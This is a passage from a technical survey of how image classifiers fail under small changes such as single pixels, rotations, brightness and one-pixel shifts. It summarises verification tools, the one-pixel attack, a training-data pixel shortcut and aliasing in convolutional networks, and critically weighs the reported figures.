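At t = 0 all three terms are zero, so h(0) = 0. At t = 1 the first term is 1 and the others are still zero, so h(1) = 1. At t = 2 the terms are 2, −2 and 0, so h(2) = 0. For t > 2, the slopes of 1, −2 and 1 cancel, so h stays at zero. The graph is a triangle that peaks at t = 1.

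The two jumps are both 1 and the outer points are 2 apart, so the glitch has magnitude 1/2. The slope is never steeper than 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The magnitude is therefore half the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest value that the bound of Chandra and colleagues allows, so no smaller upper bound can hold for all functions.

Replacing t with kt makes the hill k times narrower and multiplies both its magnitude and its Lipschitz constant by k. A given ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits the magnitude of its glitches, but larger weights raise that limit.

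Adding layers can multiply the number of hills. The function h(2t) rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. Applying it to its own output gives two hills over the same interval, applying it again gives four, and ten applications give 512 hills from only 30 ReLUs. Training is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, but the example shows that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

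### Three copies of the network

ExactLine needs a starting picture. To check whether any picture at all has a glitch in a given pixel, a tester needs a verifier, a program that either proves a property for every input in a stated set or returns a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can always settle the question given enough time.

A robustness query needs only one copy of the network. The verifier searches for an input within ε of a photograph of a car that gives another class a raw output at least as high as that of "car".

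For a glitch query, the tester would link three copies, as Chandra and colleagues do with trees, and treat them as one large network. Write z for the pixels that stay fixed and t₁ < t₂ < t₃ for the values of the varied one. If f is the raw output for "car" minus that for "truck", a canyon of magnitude α or more in f has to satisfy

f(z, t₁) − f(z, t₂) ≥ α(t₃ − t₁) and f(z, t₃) − f(z, t₂) ≥ α(t₃ − t₁).

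With α fixed, both conditions are linear in the inputs and outputs of the combined network, which is the form that verifiers generally accept.

This takes more computation than a robustness query. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative has two cases, so 20 such units have about a million combinations, and the 60 in three copies of the network have about a billion billion. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating bounds on the outputs, but the bounds are less useful with three copies, because bounding each copy separately loses the fact that nearly equal inputs must give close outputs. A global search also leaves many more units undecided between the two cases than a search in which no pixel can change by more than ε.

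### Listing every rotated picture

When the feature is a rotation angle, each pixel value follows a curve, so ExactLine does not apply directly. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem by listing all the pictures a rotation can produce. Its tool, VeriVis, assumes the software moves each pixel to the nearest position on the grid. For example, a pixel one step right of the centre stays in its row until the angle reaches 30 degrees, when it has risen half a step and moves up a row. All angles between one such move and the next, by any pixel, give the same picture, so testing one angle from each interval is enough.

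For a 299 by 299 pixel image, checking every rotation of up to 2 degrees either way requires testing at most 95,496 angles. A sweep in steps of a tenth of a degree would test 41. Brightness requires far fewer tests, because adding a whole number of grey levels allows only 511 settings, from −255 to 255. VeriVis needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on commercial services whose networks are secret.

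Pei and colleagues tested fifteen vision systems, including ten neural networks and five commercial services, with twelve transformations such as rotation, blurring and occlusion. For classifiers, they required the label of every transformed picture to be among the k classes that the system ranked highest for the original. With k = 1, the label must stay the same. On average, 31.7% of the test images passed. In the rest, they found thousands of violations, up to 64.8 times as many as gradient-based search methods found. However, the number of violations is a poor measure of the number of separate failures. If a picture is mislabeled over a tenth of a degree of rotation, that single band could contain more than 2,000 of the 95,496 rotated pictures. A tester who has the label at every angle could count bands instead and see which of them end with a return to the original label.

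### Bounding each pixel

Image software often calculates a rotated pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. The weights change continuously with the angle, so almost every angle gives a slightly different picture. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) treats pixel values as real numbers, which makes the set of pictures infinite. Its system, DeepG, plots each pixel's value against the angle and encloses the curve between two straight lines.

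In DeepG's worked example, one pixel of a handwritten digit changes as the digit rotates from 0 to 45 degrees (0.785 radians). DeepG samples the pixel at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians and gets 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. It then finds the line that stays at or below all five samples with the smallest average gap, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians. This line could still be above the curve between samples, so DeepG splits the range into short intervals, evaluates the gap in the middle of each and uses a limit on the slope to calculate the worst possible gap elsewhere. It finds a possible error of 0.08, adds a tolerance of 0.02 and lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ. It finds the upper line in the same way.

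DeepG gives the two lines for every pixel to a verifier, which carries similar bounds through the layers. If the lowest possible output for the correct class is above the highest possible output for every other class, the label is correct at every angle in the range. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the verifier may have failed because the space between the lines includes combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces.

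Balunović and colleagues trained two networks on rotated pictures and adversarial examples, one with 9,618 neurons for handwritten digits from MNIST and one with 45,216 for photographs from CIFAR-10. They proved 87.8% of the correctly classified digits safe for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and the same percentage of the CIFAR-10 photographs for up to 10 degrees. For a network with 312,000 neurons, they proved 91.1% of the correctly classified images safe, but only for rotations of up to 2 degrees, and the verifier took almost nine minutes per image. They tested brightness only together with other changes. For pictures of clothing, they combined a rotation of up to 10 degrees with small changes in contrast and a brightness shift of up to 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, and proved 71.4% safe.

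Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) introduced a much faster version of the method, Super-DeepG, in *Certified geometric robustness*. They work at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and eventually aim to verify networks that detect runways. Super-DeepG replaces two slow steps. An optimal lower line must touch at least one sample, so Super-DeepG uses a formula to calculate the best line through each sample and keeps the best one, instead of calling an optimisation program. It also divides the range into equal parts from the start, whereas DeepG repeatedly splits the worst part. A graphics processor can therefore calculate the bounds for all pixels in parallel.

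The table shows results from their comparison. The first five rows use the 2019 networks, and each row covers 100 test pictures. Both methods divide the range into intervals and prove each one separately. The last row uses a network for TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. This network had no special training for rotations, and DeepG does not scale to it.

| Pictures and range | Interval | Classified correctly | Proved by DeepG | Proved by Super-DeepG | Seconds per picture, DeepG | Seconds per picture, Super-DeepG |
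|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 98 | 86 | 86 | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98 | 98 | 98 | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 74 | 65 | 65 | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 79 | 69 | 75 | 248.13 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 2% | 72 | 69 | 69 | 278.29 | 0.71 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 0.02° | 59 | – | 18 | – | 3.73 |

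Super-DeepG was up to 526 times as fast as DeepG, but part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG ran on a graphics card.

The two MNIST rows show that a failed proof does not mean that rotation changes a digit's label. With intervals of 6 degrees, 12 correctly classified digits remained unproved. With intervals of 1 degree, both methods proved all 98 for the same network. For those 98 digits, no rotation sweep within 30 degrees can find a change of label, however small its steps. The correct class's score may still fall, because the proof only requires it to stay above the scores of the other classes.

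The 2019 results for CIFAR-10 also help show whether a sweep misses failures between its steps. Balunović and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of each photograph and found an error for 10.8% of the photographs. They proved 87.8% safe, which left only 1.4%, or about one photograph, undecided. So nearly every photograph that this network got wrong at some angle had a range of failing angles wide enough for 100 random trials to find. This is evidence against many very narrow failing ranges that a sweep would miss, but it comes from a small network and fewer than 100 photographs.

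Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how the network was trained. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier fast enough to run during training, so that the network learns to be easy to certify. This verifier encloses each pixel between two constants, which is faster but looser than using sloping lines. Cohen and colleagues compared the two approaches for rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10. On a network trained for the faster verifier, both certified about 63% of 10,000 test pictures. On the 2019 network, the faster verifier certified at most 23%, even with intervals of two millionths of a degree, while Super-DeepG reached 65%.

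### A stronger fire should not lower the score

These proofs all require the label to stay the same. In some applications, the correct direction of change is also known. *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to verify an airborne wildfire detector made by the defence company Elbit Systems, and a later *veriFIRE* paper (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

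One network in the system picks out suspicious spots in infrared images. A second network, with 92,481 parameters, takes two 25-by-25-pixel crops, one from an earlier frame without a fire and one from the current frame, and computes a score. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold.

Refaeli and colleagues took real background recordings and added an artificial fire signal to the current frame. The feature is the signal's strength, α (here unrelated to glitch magnitude), which ranges from 1 to 2. The score should never fall as α increases. They checked a weaker property, that the score at every α is at least as high as the score at α = 1. A detector with scores of 0.6, 0.9, 0.65 and 0.9 as the fire grows would pass, even though its score drops from 0.9 to 0.65.

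To use an existing verifier, they added a layer in front of the network. The layer takes α as its only input, multiplies the fire pattern by α, and adds the background. This reduces the verifier's input from 1,250 pixel values to one number. They created 2,011 queries, one for each pair of a background and a fire pattern. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, resolved each query in under five minutes. It proved the property for 1,134 pairs and found a counterexample for the other 877, or 43.6%.

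So for more than two in five samples, some stronger fire gets a lower score than the original. The stated property therefore fails repeatedly on realistic backgrounds. The severity depends on the size of the drops, which Refaeli and colleagues do not report. A fall from 0.999 to 0.998 counts as a counterexample but would not affect an alert. Because changing the signal strength moves the input along a straight line, ExactLine should be able to compute the full score curve for each sample if the network uses ReLUs. The curve would show the depth of every drop, any dips that the weaker property allows, and whether the score ever falls below the alert threshold.

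They also tested whether the fire stays above the alert threshold when the sensor blurs it. This property has four parameters: horizontal position, vertical position, amount of blur and intensity. Moving from one parameter to four made most of the queries too hard to settle within the limit of four hours each. The verifier proved 548 cases, found 212 counterexamples and ran out of time on 1,251. (These add up to 2,011, but the description of the experiment gives 1,698 queries.) The reported average of 2,188 seconds per query is too low, because it matches the other figures only if the queries that ran out of time count as zero seconds. The solved queries alone averaged about 5,800 seconds.

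### The limits of a proof

A proof covers only the stated range, pictures and network. The MNIST result does not cover a rotation of 31 degrees or another digit, and it would no longer hold if the network were retrained. It also uses a formula for rotation that leaves out how turning a real camera changes the edges of the picture and the noise in the sensor. The blur proofs have a similar gap. The verifier could not handle the manufacturer's blur function, so Refaeli and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network that imitates it. They checked the imitation on sample values and plan to verify it formally.

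Another gap arises because proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so a network that adds 16,777,216 to an input of 1 and then subtracts it returns 0 instead of 1. Ordinary networks make much smaller errors, which matter only when two outputs are almost equal. This can affect the wildfire property because both sides of its inequality are equal at α = 1. Near that point, rounding alone could create an apparent counterexample or hide a real one.

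Verifiers can also have bugs, and they usually work on an exported copy of the network, which may differ from the one in use. A counterexample is easy to check by running the original network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check because it may rest on millions of calculations. One remedy, which Refaeli and colleagues list among recent advances, is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a smaller, simpler program can check each step.

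## Changing the value of a single pixel

For a single small picture, a computer can try every value of every pixel. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Each value has 255 alternatives, so there are 783,360 ways to change exactly one. At 10,000 pictures a second, classifying these variants would take 78 seconds. The tester would then have 3,072 complete sweeps, which would include every glitch that changing a single value can produce in that picture. The 38 million variants of a 224 by 224 picture would take almost 11 hours at 1,000 pictures a second. A grey MNIST digit has only 199,920 variants. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) list an exhaustive search on MNIST among the 32 studies they reviewed in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*.

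Most researchers have asked more broadly whether any pixel, set to any colour, changes the label. The three colour values of a pixel can then change together, giving about 16.8 million colours at each of 1,024 positions. Testing all 17 billion variants of one small picture would take 20 days at 10,000 a second, so researchers test only a selection.

### The one-pixel attack

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) calls a pixel critical if changing it produces a picture that the network misclassifies, and shows examples. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Su, Vargas and Sakurai then measured how often they could find such a pixel.

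Su and colleagues searched with differential evolution, an optimisation method that combines candidate answers to make better ones. Each candidate is five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each round, it makes 400 new ones, each by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third. (The printed formula has a sum in place of the difference, presumably by mistake, since they call it the usual formula.) A new candidate replaces its predecessor if it works better, and the search stops after at most 100 rounds. Like VeriVis, the search needs only the classifier's outputs, in this case the scores.

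For CIFAR-10, "better" meant a higher score for a chosen wrong class, and Su and colleagues repeated the search for all nine wrong classes. They attacked three convolutional networks, first on a version of the test set from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. This version has 300,000 pictures, including blurred and rotated copies and some with a few bad pixels. They then used the original test set, but only the pictures that the network classified correctly. The table gives the share of pictures for which they found a one-pixel change that produced a wrong label.

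| Network | Accuracy, Kaggle set | Attack succeeds, Kaggle set | Random search succeeds, Kaggle set | Attack succeeds, original set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 86.9% | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 87.7% | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 85.5% | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The Kaggle rates are better known, but they include pictures that the network already got wrong. Those pictures explain only a small part of the gap between the two sets, because even if every one of them counted as a success, the rate among the others would still be between 57% and 69%. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were harder to fool on the original set because they were more accurate and more confident there. They also modified two of the networks slightly and, at least when aiming for a chosen class, used a shorter search. A fairer summary is that the attack succeeded on about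 three in ten clean photographs that the network classified correctly.

The true share of pictures with a critical pixel could be higher. The search covered an average of 12,400 to 20,000 variants per picture, about one in a million of those available, so it could have missed such pixels.

The random search is a better guide to how common these pixels are, but Su and colleagues describe it inconsistently, both as 100 random changes per picture and as 80,000 evaluations. If a search of 100 random changes to a picture finds a wrong label half the time, about one change in 144 produces a wrong label. If the search takes 80,000 changes, the figure is about one in 115,000. Their conclusion that vulnerable pixels are "quite common" in two of the networks depends heavily on which description is right.

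They also attacked AlexNet, an older network, on 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Here the search tried only to lower the score of the correct class. It succeeded on 16% of the photographs, and the winning wrong class scored 0.23 on average. The CIFAR-10 networks gave their wrong answers much higher scores, averaging between 0.54 and 0.60 on the original set. All these averages are well below the 97.47% confidence that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports for the same attack, presumably from an earlier version of the attack paper.

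The changes affect only one pixel, but on average they moved each of its colour values by 123 to 158 levels out of 255. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) points out that people can see the altered pixel, which usually looks like an artifact. The classifier's new label is still wrong, because a bright dot doesn't turn a photograph of a ship into a photograph of something else. Whether this is a robustness violation depends on how the tester measures distance. It is one if the limit is a single changed pixel, but not if the limit is a few grey levels in any pixel.

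A successful attack also doesn't establish a glitch, because it yields only two pictures and doesn't show whether the score recovers. The search chooses the pixel's position and changes its three colour values at once, so it ranges over many pixels instead of sweeping one. A tester could follow it with a sweep that moves the pixel gradually from its old colour to the new one and on to the edge of the colour range. This path is a straight line, so ExactLine could compute the whole score curve along it. If the label changed once and stayed changed, the picture would only have crossed a class boundary.

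Many of the pictures seem to have been close to a class boundary before the attack. The attack could often change a picture's classification from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to automobile, and dog and cat were again a vulnerable pair on the original test set. Su and colleagues also found some pictures that one pixel could push into several classes, including a picture of a dog that it could push into any of the other nine. The recurring pairs suggest that the attack exposes a general difficulty in telling similar animals apart, and that the particular pixel may not matter much.

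### Whether the weak spot is a point or a region

In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019), two of the same researchers, studied why changing a single pixel has such an effect. Each convolutional layer in a network produces several grids of numbers, called feature maps. Vargas and Su compared these maps for the original and altered pictures. For every layer, they subtracted one picture's maps from the other's and plotted the largest difference at each position.

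In a ResNet, a network with many convolutional layers, the difference began as a dot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map by the last layer. Some spreading is unavoidable, because a layer that combines 3-by-3 neighbourhoods passes the change on to a 3-by-3 square, and the next layer widens this to 5 by 5. After 16 such layers, a change at the centre can reach every part of a 32-by-32 picture, although the design does not determine how strong the change remains.

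How strongly a change spread through the layers didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. One failed change, to a picture of a cat, faded almost completely. But another, to a picture of a horse, stayed as strong as a successful attack and lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.52 without altering the label. A third, to a picture of an airplane, spread just as strongly but lowered the score only from 1.00 to 0.99. The average differences looked much the same for the 318 successes as for the 682 failures. The spreading shows how a pixel can influence the output, but it doesn't explain why some pixels change the label.

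Vargas and Su then tested whether the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and succeeded on 1,638 with the ResNet and 2,934 with LeNet, a much smaller network. For each success, they applied the same change to a pixel chosen at random from the whole picture and, separately, to one of the eight pixels next to the original.

| Pixel changed | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
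| Random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

If changing one pixel makes a classifier mislabel an image, changing an adjacent pixel is seven to ten times as likely to do the same as changing a random pixel. The vulnerable area is therefore usually larger than one pixel. It is also patchy, because on average only two or three of the eight neighbours have this effect. Vargas and Su describe nearby pixels as "equally vulnerable", which is stronger than these figures support.

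They conclude that the vulnerable part is a receptive field, the patch of the picture that feeds one number in a convolutional layer. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields. However, successful attacks cluster near the centre of the picture, where the object usually is. A pixel adjacent to a successful one is therefore also near the centre, while a random pixel may be in a corner, and this alone would produce some of the difference between them. Testing pixels at distances of two, three and four, and comparing them with random pixels equally far from the centre, would show how much of the effect is local.

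If a change that works at one pixel also works at 3.1% of random pixels, it works at about 32 of the picture's 1,024 pixels on average. A typical picture may therefore have dozens of pixels where the change works, as we would expect if the picture was already close to a decision boundary. But a few pictures with hundreds of such pixels each could produce the same average.

*DeepAdversaries* (2021), a study of galaxy classification, lists detector faults, readout errors, cosmic rays and image compression as causes of single-pixel errors without an attacker, and uses the one-pixel attack to imitate them. However, the attack searches for the most harmful pixel, while a cosmic ray hits pixels at random. Multiplying the random-pixel rates by the share of vulnerable pictures gives a rough estimate of how often such accidents would cause a misclassification, about 1% of correctly classified pictures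 for the ResNet and 3% for LeNet. These may be overestimates, because the random pixels were given a colour change that an optimiser had already found to work elsewhere in the same picture.

### A pixel planted in the training data

The attack chooses a new position and colour for every picture, so its success rate can't show whether any particular pixel has a special role. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave particular pixels such a role, aiming to let people publish pictures that would be useless for training a classifier. For each class, they chose one position and one colour and set that pixel to that colour in every training picture of the class.

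They restricted the colours to the eight in which red, green and blue are each at their minimum or maximum, which leaves 8,192 combinations of position and colour for a CIFAR-10 picture. For each combination, they measured how much the pixel would change in each picture of the class, then divided the average change by the variance. The best combination makes a large change that is almost the same in every picture. If the pictures in a class are nearly always dark at some position, a white pixel there would score highly. The calculation uses no network and takes about 30 seconds for the whole data set.

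A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures classified 94.0% of the test pictures correctly. When trained on the altered set, it got nearly all the training pictures right but only 15.6% of the unaltered test pictures (guessing would give 10%). Accuracy fell just as far for other designs, including two small vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. Wu and colleagues found that enlarging a network from 0.37 million to 146 million parameters did not help.

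They confirmed the cause by moving the planted changes to other pictures. When they applied a change from a picture of one class to a picture of another, the network gave the change's label 72.4% of the time. This figure may understate the pixel's influence. They transferred the difference in colour instead of the colour itself, so the pixel did not always have the colour the network had learned.

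The same pixels hardly affected a network trained on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy on the training pictures fell from 99.96% to 99.52% when they were added. An extreme colour at a fixed position is therefore nearly harmless by default, and its effect on the network trained on the altered set came from the training data. In that set, the pixel is a spurious feature that predicts the label perfectly, so the network could classify the pictures without learning what the objects look like.

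This is a systematic failure with a known cause. If a tester swept the planted pixel for "ship" in a photograph of a car, the label would probably change near the planted colour, and the same would happen in most other photographs. A tester can check any pixel found by an attack by making the same change in a thousand other pictures. If the change works on hundreds of them, that would suggest the network learned something in training that causes the failure, whereas a change that works on only one is probably exploiting a peculiarity of that picture.

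Which remedy works also depends on the cause. Adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered to fool it, left accuracy at 11.1%. In these experiments it changed each value by at most eight levels, and the planted pixels differ from their surroundings by far more. Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training picture, raised accuracy to 61.7%, since a network can't rely on a pixel that is sometimes missing. Combining Cutout with RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations, raised it to 79.7%.

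### Confident labels from a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied pictures with nothing planted in them. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that a network needs to reach its usual answer. With a threshold of 0.99, for example, a set of pixels is sufficient if the score for the class stays at or above 0.99 when the average colour replaces all the other pixels. To find a small sufficient set, they removed pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the score least.

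For CIFAR-10 networks, the sufficient sets averaged less than 5% of the picture, or about 51 pixels, and look like scattered dots to a person. When Carter and colleagues kept only the best 5% of pixels in every test picture, three networks trained on whole pictures classified the remnants as accurately as the originals. The average score for the predicted class rose by between 0.012 and 0.035. Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels where a person sees nothing relevant.

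Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remaining pixels, and these networks did almost as well on the pixels kept from the test pictures. They conclude that these pixels carry real statistical information about the class, present in the data set, that a network can exploit. However, an existing network's answer determined which pixels were kept, so their positions could reveal that answer, which is usually correct, even if their colours revealed little.

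The dots do not carry over well between networks. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own remnants correctly. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly, and two other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. The networks all rely on a few meaningless pixels, but mostly on different ones, so testing one network may not show which pixels matter in another.

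A whole picture may contain many separate sets of pixels that are each sufficient for the network's classification, and changing a pixel in one set would leave the others intact. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network that can classify a picture from 51 pixels is sensitive to a change in one of them. The reduced pictures are not valid inputs, because people can't agree on what they show. Sufficient sets are more directly linked to ordinary errors. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified pictures often had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, so the size of the set may help to identify answers worth checking.

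### How many changes are always enough

Some sensitivity to small changes is unavoidable for any classifier. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider all possible pictures of n by n pixels with h colour values per pixel. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one picture and at most half of all of them. For any number c above zero, they prove that the share of pictures in an interesting class that keep their label under every change of up to

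2 + c√h · n

values is less than 2 exp(−2c²).

For small colour pictures, n is 32 and h is 3. To bring the share of resistant pictures below 1%, c has to be about 1.63. The formula then shows that, whatever the classifier, changing at most 92 of a picture's 3,072 values can change the label of more than 99% of the pictures in such a class. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit is 633 of 150,528 values. The number of changes grows with the side of the picture, while the total number of values grows with its area, so larger pictures need a smaller share of their values changed.

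The proof treats each picture as a point and joins two points if their pictures differ in one value. Any set of at most half the points grows quickly when all points within about n steps are added. If too many pictures in a class were far from any picture with a different label, the class would have to be larger than it is.

This does not predict one-pixel failures, because a pixel has only three values and, for small colour pictures, the formula gives no useful bound for changes to fewer than 34 values. No stronger general theorem could predict them either, because Dai and Gifford also describe a classifier that resists such changes. It adds up all the values in a picture and answers 1 if the total is at least half the maximum and 0 otherwise. By their formula, at least 64% of the small colour pictures in one of its classes keep their label whatever happens to a single pixel, and at least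 95% do at 224 by 224. This classifier would be useless for recognising objects, but it shows that one-pixel failures must come from something more specific than the number of dimensions.

The theorem also counts every possible picture equally, and nearly all possible pictures look like static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction that the theorem would hold whether all or none of them were among the resistant exceptions. Dai and Gifford note that the same limits apply to a person who labels pictures on a screen, so a classifier could reach those limits without making any mistake a person would notice.

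### Evidence on newer networks

The 2017 attack rates come from networks that classified 85–88% of the Kaggle pictures correctly. A WideResNet that Wu and colleagues trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures reached 96.1% on the original test set, and it may not have as many critical pixels. Morshed and colleagues searched for studies published up to February 2026 and found almost no standardised results for vision transformers or for the image-reading part of models such as CLIP, which match pictures with text. They caution that this gap doesn't show that newer networks are either safer or weaker. They also warn against ranking attacks by their published success rates, because the studies used different pictures, networks and search budgets.

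*GreedyPixel* (2025) presents an attack that alters a picture one pixel at a time, and tests it on models including a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The attack was less effective on ImageNet, where a limited number of queries allowed it to modify only some of the pixels. This agrees with the lower rate for AlexNet in 2017, but the evidence is indirect because the attack changes many pixels and so gives no rate for changing only one.

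## Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving an image by one pixel often changes the label a convolutional network gives it. This is surprising because the network applies the same weights at every position, and a person would hardly notice the shift. Such shifts happen whenever a camera moves slightly, so these errors can occur without an attacker.

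### One pixel to the side

Azulay and Weiss showed 1,000 random ImageNet photographs to six trained networks. From each photograph they made two pictures one pixel apart, using four procedures:

- cut a random square out of the photograph, move the square diagonally by one pixel, and resize it to the size the network expects, usually 224 by 224;
- shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it in a black frame, and move it by one pixel;
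- do the same, but fill the frame with colours averaged from nearby parts of the photograph;
- leave the shrunken photograph where it is and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

They measured how often the label changed and how much the score changed, on average, for the class that ranked highest in the first picture. The average change in score helps show whether the labels that changed were close to a tie.

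The table gives their results for the cropped square and the black frame. Keras and PyTorch are software packages that supply ready-trained networks.

| Network | Label changes, crop | Label changes, black frame | Mean score change, crop | Mean score change, black frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
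| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues tried thousands of variants of each picture. Azulay and Weiss made one fixed change without searching, so their percentages estimate how often an ordinary small shift changes the prediction. The two copies of ResNet50 share a design but differ by a factor of two on crops, so the details of training or preparation seem to matter about as much as the design.

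Some of the flips were more than near-ties, but few can have been complete reversals of a confident answer. For the Keras ResNet50 with a black frame, the score changed by 0.093 on average and 29% of the labels flipped. Even if the scores for the other 71% of pictures did not change at all, the scores for the pictures whose labels flipped would have changed by only 0.32 on average.

Comparing two pictures is not enough to establish a glitch, so it matters that Azulay and Weiss also plotted the score as an object moved across the frame or grew pixel by pixel. The curves for InceptionResNetV2, their most accurate network, are jagged, with abrupt drops between pictures that look identical.

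### Aliasing

A convolutional layer without any shortcuts would handle shifts perfectly. If the car moves one pixel, every feature map moves one pixel with it. Many networks end by averaging each map over all positions, and that average does not depend on where the car is.

To save computation, however, networks repeatedly discard values, typically keeping only every second one in each direction. The spacing between the values a layer keeps is its stride. Suppose one row of a feature map is

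0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

A layer with a stride of two keeps the first, third and fifth values, which are 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the layer keeps 1, 1, 1, so the next layer receives completely different numbers even though the pattern has only moved. Engineers call this aliasing. It also makes wheels appear to turn backwards in films, because the camera takes too few frames per turn. According to the sampling theorem, avoiding aliasing requires at least two samples for each cycle of the fastest variation in the signal. This row completes a cycle every two places, so a stride of two supplies only one sample per cycle.

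If the layer averages each value with its neighbour before discarding any values, both rows become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, and so on. The layer then keeps the same values whether or not the picture has moved, but its output for this fine pattern is now also the same as for a uniform grey.

Aliasing should also make the score repeat every 32 pixels as the image shifts, apart from effects at the edges. When the image shifts by two pixels, a layer with a stride of two outputs the same values, moved by one place. With two such layers, this takes a shift of four pixels, and with the five in ResNet50, it takes 32. A shift of 32 pixels therefore moves the final maps by exactly one place and leaves their averages unchanged, but smaller shifts can change the score. A repeating curve that is not flat has to return to every value it leaves, so aliasing produces canyons and hills at most 32 pixels wide.

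In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) checked for this repetition inside a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 by comparing the feature maps for every possible shift of a picture. Before the network reduced the resolution of its feature maps, they moved exactly with the picture. After the first reduction, they did so only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each later reduction doubled that number. After the fifth it was 32, the full width of a CIFAR-10 picture. Pixels that left one side re-entered on the other, so a shift of 32 restored the original. The prediction holds at each layer, but these pictures are too small to show the final score repeating.

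A vision transformer divides the image into patches, which is also a form of sampling. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) plotted the score of DINOv2, a large transformer, as the view slid sideways over a photograph. For one photograph of a spider, the score clearly oscillates, which they attribute to the patches. This fits the prediction, but a measured period would be stronger evidence than a few plotted curves.

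The best evidence that discarding values causes the problem comes from two similar networks that Azulay and Weiss trained on CIFAR-10, one that discarded values as usual and one that kept them all. Both were about 80% accurate. The network that kept all its values gave the same output wherever they placed the picture in a black frame, even though its training included no pictures of that size. This is not a practical remedy because large pictures would need far too much computation.

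### Blurring before sampling

Zhang's remedy is to blur each feature map before discarding values. This had seemed incompatible with max-pooling, a common step that keeps the largest value in each small block. Zhang pointed out that max-pooling takes the maximum at every position and then discards most of the results, so the blur can go between these two steps.

His example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the larger value in each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one place, the same step gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur that weights three neighbouring values 1, 2, 1, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The largest difference between them falls from 1 to 0.25.

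He retrained several networks with this change and measured how often two randomly shifted crops of the same photograph received different labels. The table shows the ImageNet results for his widest filter, which spans five values.

| Network | Labels differ, original | Labels differ, blurred | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21.8% | 17.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
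| VGG16 | 11.5% | 9.8% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet18 | 14.9% | 11.8% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| ResNet50 | 10.8% | 8.7% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
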